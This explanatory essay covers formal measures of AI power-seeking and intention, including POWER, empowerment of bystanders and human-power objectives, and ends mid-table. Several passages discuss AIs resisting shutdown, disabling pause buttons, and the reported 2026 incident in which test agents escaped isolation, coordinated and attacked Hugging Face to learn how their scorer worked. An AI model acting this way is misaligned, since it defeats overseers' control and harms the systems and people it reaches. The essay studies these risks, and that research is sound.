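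Correlating the rewards also fixes only the score, not the result of Turner and colleagues' theorem about options. The theorem gives equal weight to every reassignment of the correlated rewards, including those in which the study is nearly equivalent to eight of the colours and the ninth differs. Since the nine off states offer a copy of everything the agent can do from the study, at least as many reassignments still favour being off as favour the study.

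Turner later called it unrealistic to treat every reassignment as a goal someone might specify. In practice, people reward a Pac-Man player for eating dots or a football program for scoring touchdowns, and most reassignments of those rewards follow no simple rule. The critic had suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, which tend to give similar states similar rewards. Turner agreed that a designer could add this weighting to POWER, but he wasn't sure it would have the intended effect, because many goals about an action log are simple too. The length of a description also depends on the language. "Off" is short in English, but a language could just as well have a single word for "off with a green light" and need a long phrase for "off".

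### Scoring only some features

A more drastic fix is to average only over reward functions that depend on a fixed list of features. This would also work for the board of switches. If the list includes the agent's room and whether the agent is on, but not the colour of its light, being off has a POWER of 1/2 however many colours there are. Adding an action log to the state description doesn't change this value either.

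The drawback is that a feature left off the list no longer counts. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The critic replied that a reward function that ignores the vase gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking it. Suppose the robot is very patient and could stay in any of four places.

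| Features that rewards can depend on | POWER with the vase intact | POWER with the vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position and the vase | 8/9 | 4/5 |
| Robot's position only | 4/5 | 4/5 |

An intact vase doubles the number of final outcomes when the description of a state includes the vase, because the robot can still break it later. If the description leaves the vase out, breaking it doesn't change the robot's POWER, so a penalty on changes in POWER would not protect the vase.

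Choosing features "that people care about" therefore requires knowing what those are, including the ones nobody mentions because they take them for granted. Such a list suits a measure of what people stand to lose, but it may predict the agent's behavior poorly, since the agent's goals might depend on features that people find meaningless. Forecasting that behavior requires a list that fits the agent.

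Even a trivial feature can matter because of what it affects. Suppose an electronic lock elsewhere in the building reads the status light and opens a different door for each colour. A designer who left the colour and the doors out of the model would still assign the machine a POWER of 1/2 when off, although it could open any of nine doors.

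## Whose power the score measures

A machine that can open nine doors by changing the colour of its light can use this ability only if it knows about the lock. POWER doesn't account for this knowledge, because it averages the results of optimal policies, and an optimal policy picks the right colour whether or not the machine can find out which one that is. Turner and colleagues use the example of a lottery. Some policy chooses a winning ticket, so you count as able to win under POWER, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

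POWER overstates what you can achieve only when the answer already exists. If the organisers draw the lottery numbers after you buy your ticket, even the best policy depends on luck, and POWER measures your chances correctly. With scratch cards, the winning card is already in the shop, and the optimal policy is to buy it. If a win is worth 1 and one card in a million wins, that policy is worth 1, but you can expect only a millionth because you don't know which card to buy.

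Passwords work like scratch cards because some sequence of keystrokes opens any account. A program that can reach a login page therefore already has nearly all the POWER that the account would give it. In the online shop test described earlier, finding the hidden password would hardly have changed a patient agent's POWER.

### What this agent knows how to do

In the same appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents that don't choose optimally. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow, which is informally the best one it knows about. A state's suboptimal POWER is the average reward per step that these policies earn from the next step onwards, averaged over reward functions. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this equals ordinary POWER.

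In their example, the agent has 10^(10^10) actions. At the start, half of the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn to reach three of the five outcomes, but it will almost certainly never find the two that each require one specific action.

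With independent, uniformly random rewards and a perfectly patient agent, the scores are as follows.

| What the agent knows | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three outcomes | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent with partial knowledge has more power on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes, than on the right, where it can reliably reach only one. An agent that knows everything has more power on the right. Going left in the same building therefore counts as power-seeking for the first agent but not for the second.

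The score at the start also rises from 1/2 to 5/6, even though the agent hasn't moved. Ordinary POWER can't measure this kind of gain because it is calculated as if the agent already knew every route. That is a serious omission in a measure meant to capture instrumental convergence, since Bostrom's original list of instrumental goals included better cognition.

The suboptimal version also avoids an objection from an online discussion of POWER. The objection is that every decision in a finite life closes off some options, so a measure based on open options seems to give babies more power than adults. But a baby has hardly any policies for bringing about any particular one of its many possible futures, so its suboptimal POWER is low and grows as the child learns.

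Pol is difficult to define because it has to specify what the agent would do under every reward function in the average, including goals the agent has never had. Researchers can ask a language model to pursue many different goals and watch what it does. But for a system built around a single goal, it isn't clear what pursuing a different one would mean. The same critic imagined a superhuman paperclip maximiser whose design makes it useless for anything except making paperclips. It would score low on an average over goals, yet most people would call it powerful and have good reason to worry about it.

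An evaluator who doesn't know what an agent has learned can still use ordinary POWER as an upper bound, since no policy does better than an optimal one. But the bound applies to each state separately and doesn't determine which state gives the agent more power. In the example, an evaluator who wrongly believed the agent hadn't found the two rare actions would guard the left-hand route when she should guard the right-hand one.

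### When one agent's gain costs others

Every score so far measures a single agent's power. Any other people in the model are part of the transition function. An AI can therefore gain as much POWER by copying a key as by stealing the only one, although only the theft locks the owner out.

Tarsney shows that one agent can have power without any loss to others. In his example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

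Everyone can have absolute power here because each person's score is calculated with the others' present behaviour held fixed. They couldn't all use that power at once, since two friends who insisted on different pizzas couldn't both get their way. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, because one agent can secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves for future work the question of when seeking power means taking it from others.

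Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of anyone else in the environment. Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this. On Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent with more power is better placed to achieve its goals, whether it aims to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. So whether people lose anything depends on the agent's goals.

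One might reply that an agent that wants to keep its options open has to take as many resources as it can and stop people from using theirs against it. Thorstad answers with Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close options too, because the agent might have fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also separates resisting shutdown from disempowering humanity. Resistance helps explain why a system already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but it gives no reason to think the system would try.

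He is right that the theorems don't prove this step. Still, a system that resists shutdown has taken one option away from its operators. If the off switch was their only means of controlling it, they can no longer influence anything it does. That could matter far more for a system that runs a port than for one that counts sheep.

This example, which doesn't come from these papers, quantifies the difference. An AI chooses whichever of three outcomes gives it the highest reward. Its rewards for the outcomes are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, so its expected reward is 3/4. The AI's choice also determines a person's reward. Her rewards are uniformly random over the same range, and they may be identical to the AI's, independent of them, or exactly opposed (1 minus the AI's reward for each outcome).

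| Her rewards compared with the AI's | AI expects | She expects | She would expect if she chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Independent | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Opposed | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The AI's score is the same in every row, so it gives no information about how the person fares. If the AI takes the choice away from her, she loses 0, 1/4 or 1/2, depending on how their goals are related.

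Even in the first row, she does well without having any power. Suppose she changes her mind and her new rewards are unrelated to her old ones. If the AI keeps acting on the old ones, her expected reward is 1/2, the same as if the outcome were picked at random. She has as much power as someone who makes the choice herself only if the AI would also follow her new goals. A measure of her power therefore has to vary her goals while holding fixed how the AI would respond, which a measure of her present satisfaction doesn't do.

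When their goals are independent, the AI and the person can also compromise. If they took the outcome with the highest combined reward, each would get 0.675 on average. Compared with the AI choosing alone, the AI would get 0.075 less and the person 0.175 more.

### Scoring several agents at once

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to several agents in Bayesian games, where players can have private information, such as what they want. The main choice in any such extension is what to assume about the other players. One natural option is to hold their strategies fixed and measure the best result a player could get against them.

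A children's game shows the effect of that choice. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the second wins it if they don't. When both play at random, neither could expect more than 1/2 by playing differently, so each has a power of 1/2 and their powers add up to 1, the size of the prize. If the first player instead always shows heads while the second still plays at random, the second could win every time by always showing tails, so the second player's power is 1. The first player's power is still 1/2, so their powers now add up to 3/2.

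In a contest over a fixed prize, the players' power adds up to the value of the prize only when no player could do better by changing strategy. Otherwise, the total is larger. Two careless rivals can therefore both have a lot of power. As they become more skilled, gains in one player's power increasingly reduce the other's.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured POWER in simulated gridworlds in a 2022 series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. In a gridworld, an agent moves from cell to cell or stays where it is. Harris and Suo asked whether AI systems that learn faster than humans would compete with humans by default. They drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution.

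The first experiments used a single agent. On a three-by-three grid, it had more POWER in the centre than in a corner, because more cells were within reach. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it can be in any of three cells at the next step from a corner, for a POWER of 3/4, and in any of five from the centre, for 5/6. In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had about the same high POWER at every junction. At γ = 0.99, the highest scores were in a few cells near the middle of the maze, within reach of everything else.

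Harris and Suo then added a second agent, with one representing a human and the other a dominant AI. When the agents' final goals were unrelated, their means of reaching those goals still tended to conflict. On average, the agents competed over positions, although neither had any interest in thwarting the other.

The choice among three outcomes shows how this can happen. With independent rewards, each side expects a reward of 3/4 if it chooses and 1/2 if the other side does. Their preferences over outcomes are unrelated, not opposed, but on average each side wants to be the one who chooses, and only one can. If their rewards were identical, neither would care who chose.

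The result supports the idea that competition doesn't require hostility, but Harris and Suo drew their conclusion only for the small grids they examined. In the single-agent maps, the differences in score between neighbouring cells are tiny when γ is high. A far-sighted agent that can still get to the middle of the maze later therefore has little reason to fight over it now, unless its rival could shut it out permanently. When a reader questioned whether AI systems would have such an advantage over people in the short term, Harris and Suo agreed that their set-up was a useful model of the long-run limit but not of the transition to it.

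When other agents can respond, an agent can also benefit from having fewer options. In the same discussion, a reader described two people haggling over a used car who would both settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer can make a binding public promise never to pay more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept that price, so the buyer gets a better deal by giving up options. A simple count of options would show the buyer losing power, but POWER can show the gain if the model includes the seller's reaction to the promise.

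### Power held for someone else

When an AI system gains resources on someone's behalf, each party's power score depends on who makes the final decision about using them. Suppose an assistant buys computing time in its user's name, enough to run any one of four projects, and the user and the assistant each have independent, uniformly random rewards between 0 and 1 for the projects. If the user can redirect the work until the last moment, her expected reward is 4/5 and the assistant's is 1/2. If the assistant can ignore her, its expected reward is 4/5 and hers is 1/2.

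The assistant's score then depends on how closely the user watches it in the model. If she checks every hour, the new computers add almost nothing to what the assistant can do for goals of its own. If she is away for a month, it can use all of them for those goals until she returns. An evaluator who left the user out of the model would give the assistant the same high score in both cases.

An AI assistant can serve a person faithfully and still gain more power than she does. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an AI that does research for someone and tells her everything it finds. If she can understand only some of the findings and the AI can use all of them, both gain power, but the AI gains more.

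Many copies of a system acting together raise the opposite difficulty, because each may have no power when scored alone. Suppose eleven copies choose between two outcomes by majority vote, and ten of them will vote for the first outcome whatever happens. The remaining copy can't change the result, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as if it were off. If all eleven intend to vote for the first outcome, each has a POWER of 1/2. But the group can bring about either outcome, so its POWER is 2/3 when scored as one agent. If ten copies voted at random instead, the remaining copy's vote would decide the result about a quarter of the time, giving it a POWER of about 0.54.

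An auditor who examined the copies one by one could therefore report eleven powerless systems. Whether to score them separately or together depends on whether they can coordinate, which in turn depends on how they communicate and what they want. An evaluator who can't rule out coordination could score them as a single agent, which gives an upper limit on what they could do together. The same question arises for a company, or for a person working with an AI.

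### Assistants and bystanders

Several research groups have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how strongly their actions influence what happens next. Such an assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants, but its objective leaves out the empowerment of other people who may be using the same space.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happens to them. Their definition of bystander disempowerment compares two assistants in the same environment, the trained one and a reference one:

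disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The score adds up empowerment over the whole episode, giving later steps less weight, so it includes lasting effects as well as immediate ones. It can also detect a loss that a list of possible states would miss. For example, a passenger whose driver ignores her may still visit every part of the city, but she no longer has any influence over where she goes.

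The researchers also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose empowerment. An assistant makes a trade-off move when it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, both compared with the reference assistant. If the total loss from the extra trade-off moves is greater than anything the bystander gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, ten extra moves that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits outweigh gains of up to one bit. The result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it does attribute the loss to what the assistant regularly chooses to do, since an environment full of opportunities to harm bystanders isn't enough to cause it.

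To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant could move boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. Each row covers 100 layouts.

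| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability didn't always lead to more disempowerment. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box disempowered bystanders less often than one that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. The objective mattered most for the most capable assistants. In the last row, when the bystander tried to move near the user, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze it for three steps.

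Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less reason to stop it. If that is right, the other assistant left the bystander alone because of a modelling assumption, and the 27% is hardly evidence of consideration for others. A designer who improved that assumption might bring the freezing back.

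The results also depend on the baseline, which was an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance, so leaving it counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. Choosing a baseline therefore means implicitly taking a position on whether failing to free someone takes power away from them, which is a moral question.

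The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. An assistant that maximised the sum of the two raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not determine whose interests should come first.

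### Measuring human power directly

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective for AI systems that faces this question openly. The AI receives no reward for any task of its own. It tries to increase a score for the power of all the people it affects, now and later. To calculate one person's power, they list goals that she might have, each of them an event such as reaching a certain place. They estimate the probability V that she would achieve each goal if she had it, and combine the probabilities:

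power = log₂ (sum of V² over all the goals)

Someone who can bring about either of two events with certainty has a power of log₂ 2, or one bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to events she can bring about reliably. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different results, she can reach any of four events with a probability of 1/2. The squares add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so her power is log₂ 1, or zero bits.

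Because the formula squares probabilities, it can also give different scores to people who have no influence at all. If one of four events is certain to happen to someone whatever she does, her power is zero. If chance picks one of the four with equal probability, the squares sum to 1/4 and her power is −2 bits. She controls nothing in either case, but she scores higher when her fate is certain. That suits a designer who wants the AI to reduce uncertainty, but it mixes control with predictability, which most people would keep apart.

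Unlike POWER, the measure allows for people's habits, mistakes and false expectations about what others will do. Suppose a person chooses from a menu where each option fulfils a different goal, and she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option.

| Options on the menu | Power if she never made mistakes | Power with her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.7 bits |
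| 9 | 3.2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | −0.2 bits |

She does best with nine options. With a hundred, she gets what she wants only about 9% of the time. An AI that maximised her ideal power would keep adding options, while one that used Heitzig and Potham's score would stop.

Their model also assumes that people plan for the worst thing the AI might still do, given its commitments. They chose this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, and they don't claim that it is realistic. For example, a robot with unlabelled buttons is of little use to a person who assumes the worst about each button. By labelling the buttons and doing what the labels say, the robot raises her power without having to guess which button she will want.

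To combine different people's scores, Heitzig and Potham turn each person's power back into an effective number of options, X. At any moment, the AI rates a smaller sum of 1/X over everyone as better. Two people with two options each give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves one person a single option and gives the other a million, the sum rises to slightly more than 1. No gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss, so the formula discourages the AI from taking away anyone's last real choice.

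It protects little beyond that. Reducing someone from 1,000 options to six adds just under 1/6 to the sum, and giving a third option to someone who had two subtracts exactly 1/6, so the AI would make that trade. Some people would call this fair and others would call it confiscation, but the weights are explicit in the formula, so people can debate them. A further adjustment penalises the AI for letting total power vary much from one moment to the next.

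Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one person. A locked door blocked the person from part of the grid. The robot had no information about where she wanted to go, and its score counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about a person's actual goal. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the method divides power between people.

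An AI that cares only about human power may still protect its own power. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it could disable. They argue that it would generally disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, but leave the pause button working. If it considered itself very useful to people, it might disable the pause button too. They say it would do so only when this increased total human power, and they aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable. But the robot would judge its usefulness from its own model of the world. They warn that faulty training could make this model convenient but inaccurate, and they call for independent testers to try to break the approach.

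## Whether gaining power must be intended

A robot that disables its destroy button to keep helping people ends up in the same position as one that disables it to escape control, so the outcome definition treats them alike. A motivational definition would distinguish them, but applying it requires a way to find out why each robot acted.

### Two agents that go right

The rooms example shows how this could work with two very patient agents. A "study-seeker" gets a reward of 1 in the study and nothing anywhere else. An "option-keeper" won't learn what its rewards are until after its first move. Until then it expects them to be independent and uniformly random, so it moves to wherever POWER is highest. Going right leads to a POWER of 2/3, going left to 7/12 and switching off to 1/2. Both agents go right, and their scores are identical.

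To tell them apart, we can permanently lock the library before they move. Going right then leads to only one final room, which gives a POWER of 1/2. The study-seeker still goes right, but the option-keeper now goes left. An agent whose only reward is in the library would also lose its reason to go right, so we need a second trial with the study locked instead.

| Trial | Study-seeker | Library-seeker | Option-keeper |
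|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | Right | Right | Right |
| Library locked | Right | No reason to go right | Left |
| Study locked | No reason to go right | Right | Left |

Only the option-keeper has a reason to go right that depends on both rooms being open.

The outcome definition gives odd results in these trials. Once the library is locked, going right leads to less POWER than going left, so the study-seeker no longer counts as power-seeking, although it does the same thing for the same reason as before.

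We can also find out whether the option-keeper values options as a means or as an end by telling it, before it moves, that its only reward will be in the kitchen. It will go left if it wanted options only because it didn't know its goal, but it will still go right if it values them for their own sake.

None of the optimal agents in Turner and colleagues' analysis of this building tries to keep its options open. Each one knows its reward function, and nothing in the building happens by chance, so it can plan its whole route in advance. Locking a room it was never going to enter makes no difference to it. Going right can therefore be optimal for most reward functions even though no agent values having more options. If chance were involved, an agent could have a reason to keep its options open. For example, an agent that might find the study on fire has a reason to want the library nearby.

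### Gains that nobody aimed at

Suppose a woman unexpectedly inherits a fortune from her aunt. Her POWER rises, but this isn't power-seeking under the outcome definition, which applies to actions, because she hasn't taken one. If she then has to sign for the money, signing counts as power-seeking because it leads to more POWER than refusing. Signing would count in the same way if she had poisoned her aunt to get the money, since the definition doesn't consider intent.

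Someone who uses the outcome definition can accept this, because they use "power-seeking" as a technical label that implies no criticism. But the label still sounds critical, and a reader who learns that most optimal agents seek power may picture the poisoner, even though the result applies equally to the surprised niece.

AI agents can gain power by accident too. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a billing program, and it installs a software package because that is quicker than editing the program by hand. The installer saves a key to the company's customer records on the agent's machine without the agent knowing. Installing the package leads to more POWER than editing by hand, since an optimal policy would use the key. Under the version of POWER that allows for limited knowledge, the agent gains no POWER until it finds the key.

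Once the agent finds the key, it can report it, keep quiet or use it. We can learn far more about the agent from that choice than from the installation. But if an evaluator measures gains in power against a baseline of doing nothing, keeping quiet doesn't count as a gain, so the evaluator could flag the innocent installation and miss the suspicious silence.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

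Two formal accounts of intention could supply what the outcome definition leaves out. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that people lose their reason to act if what they want will happen anyway. On its definition, an agent intends to affect a feature of the outcome if fixing that feature in advance, alone or with others, would make another action at least as good as the one chosen, and fixing fewer of those features would not.

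To intend a particular result, the agent must also think that result possible and like it at least as much as any other result it thinks possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death.

This distinguishes the two agents in the building. If going left also led to the study, it would be as good as going right for the study-seeker, so the study-seeker intends to reach the study. If going left only made the library available, it would still be worthless to the study-seeker, so the study-seeker doesn't intend to keep the library available. For the option-keeper, going left would be as good as going right if it offered the same free choice of two rooms, so the option-keeper intends to have that choice.

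To apply the definition, an evaluator needs to know what the agent believes, how much it values each outcome, which alternatives to compare and which features of the world to list separately. Mistakes about any of these can change the answer.

The list of features matters because both agents intend to be in the hall. If the model records only the agent's position, the evaluator can't distinguish an agent that wants to get to the study from one that wants a choice of rooms. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same issue in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends only to hit the man if the model treats hitting him and killing him as separate events, but intends his death if the model treats them as one event.

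The problem of baselines also arises here, because whether an agent intends a result depends on which alternatives are considered. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with a job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Similarly, an AI agent that rents a server may intend to gain computing power when the alternative is renting nothing, but not when the alternative is renting a different server.

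The rule about the smallest set of features handles agents that act for several reasons. Suppose an agent values reaching the study at 1 and having the library as a spare at 1, and walking right subtracts 1/2. Going right is then worth 3/2, and going left is worth 0. If we lock the library, the agent still goes right, because the study is worth more than the walk subtracts, so the simple test would miss its interest in the library. If going left provided both the study and the spare library, it would be worth 2, and the agent would go left. Providing only one of them would make going left worth 1, which is less than 3/2, so the agent intends both.

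The computation needed to check sets of features grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features have more than a million combinations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the number of features that matter to an agent to be small in practice.

The same rule can also leave out an agent's larger aim. In the paper's example, a student studies because she wants both good grades and the job they will bring. Fixing her grades in advance is enough to remove her reason to study, since the job follows from them. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, and she doesn't count as intending to get the job. Likewise, an AI agent that valued both an administrator's password and the control that came with it could count as intending to get only the password. The paper's solution is to add the student's sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate feature, but an evaluator has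 to know that something is missing before adding it.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account. In the simplest form of its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were certain to cause the same outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

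The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee may need to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends all three, because it would skip any step that was going to happen without its help. Resisting shutdown is therefore intentional even if the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The definition gives the same results as before for the study-seeker and the option-keeper.

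Ward and colleagues correct a fault in the earlier definition of intending a particular result. Suppose an agent breaks into one server, and there is a small chance, which it can't influence, that an engineer will open a whole data centre to it. Getting the data centre is the best result the agent thinks possible, so under the earlier definition it intends that result and doesn't intend to get the server. Ward and colleagues instead ask what the agent intends in each set of circumstances. Under their definition, it intends to get the server in the circumstances where breaking in changes the result, and it never intends to get the data centre.

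They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect that outcome and the outcome can affect how well the agent does by its own standards. A designer could check both conditions on a diagram before building the agent, so this definition, like the outcome definition, allows some checking in advance. For instance, nothing about the library affects the study-seeker's reward, so the study-seeker can't intend to keep the library open. But meeting both conditions shows only that an agent could have the intention, and the designer may not know what a trained network values.

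### Inferring intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or values. The evaluator makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this version is equivalent to their main definition if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policies only when it strictly gains.

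They apply this to CoinRun. The agent described earlier ran on to the end even with the coin directly in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get it.

Under the test, an agent that gathers power out of habit might not count as intending to gain it. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI agent could develop the same habit with passwords. If giving it every password it needed didn't change its behaviour, it wouldn't count as intending to get them. It would still be power-seeking on a causal definition if training had reinforced the habit because passwords were useful, and its owner would still have good reason to worry.

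Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by changing the prompt and checking whether the meaning of its answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they told the model to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana".

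Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, the model refused to translate the text. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

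A test for power-seeking could easily have the same problem. To find out whether an agent is seeking administrator access, an evaluator might tell it that it already has that access and see whether it stops trying to get it. But the agent also learns from the message that someone is thinking about access, and may infer that it is allowed to use it. It would be better to grant the access without comment and let the agent discover it while it works.

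The behavioural test also applies very widely. By this test, a thermostat "intends" to warm a room because it stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and consider their definition more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. Thorstad notes that it isn't obvious that AI agents have goals and optimise them in this way. If a system behaves inconsistently, the test may mostly measure the system's sensitivity to small changes in wording.

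### The case for ignoring motive

When people lose control of a system, the reason hardly matters to them at first. Suppose an AI that runs a hospital's computers changes every administrator's password to stop a faulty program, knowing that this will lock the staff out. It would change the passwords even if the staff were going to lose access anyway, so locking them out is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. A definition that required intention would not count this as power-seeking, even though the staff still can't log in.

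Ward and colleagues' definition captures direct intent, which they distinguish from the legal category of indirect intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that the agent is almost certain its action will have. They cite the researcher Hal Ashton's example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber doesn't need anyone to die, but indirectly intends the deaths. Including indirect intent would cover the hospital system but not the coding agent that didn't know about the key. That seems a sensible place to draw the line in judging an agent, because one that knowingly accepts people's loss of control will probably do so again.

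Motives are also hard to verify. Suppose 1,000 agents have gained access they shouldn't have, and ten of them wanted power. A test of motive that is right 90% of the time would flag nine of those ten, but also 99 of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged agents would have wanted power, and the test would miss one that did. An operator who removed all 1,000 agents' access would miss none of the ten.

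This is a strong argument for responding to outcomes first, but a weaker one for ignoring motive altogether, because motives help predict what an agent will do next. The study-seeker and the option-keeper behave the same way until someone locks the library, and then they behave differently. A developer who wants to prevent the next incident needs to know which kind of agent it has.

The other advantage of the outcome definition is that a designer can calculate scores in advance, but this advantage depends on having the right model. If the designer wrongly models an agent's isolation as perfect, the agent will get a low score until it escapes.

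### What evaluators looked at in 2025 and 2026

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, the tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, misuse and whistleblowing. Self-preservation is the closest of these to power-seeking, but it covers only one source of power.

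A model that resists shutdown in such a test might be protecting itself or just trying to finish its task. In the case of the coffee robot, we could find out by making sure that another robot will fetch the coffee. If the first robot then lets someone switch it off, it was resisting shutdown only to get the coffee.

In investigations of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, evaluators weighed AI agents' actions against their stated reasons. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined both. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, as well as the messages the agents sent one another.

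OpenAI's own report relied less on the models' reasoning, at least in what it published. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the report quotes essentially none of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That standard compares behaviour with instructions and requires no judgement about power or motive. OpenAI plans to use evidence from both reasoning and behaviour in future, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists monitoring of models' written reasoning as well as alignment audits.

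According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. This is close to the behavioural test of intention. METR also wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which someone applying a causal definition needs to know.

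### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began during cybersecurity tests of several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and submit a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that they gained control over sensitive systems at both companies.

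By the time of the attack, the agents already knew how to produce the right string for any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had found the string by cheating. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agents still intended to get around one, because what an agent intends depends on what it believes.

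In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists other reasons agents gave for joining. Some cited solutions to particular tasks, and some cited shared infrastructure or login credentials.

| Definition | Is the attack power-seeking? |
|---|---|
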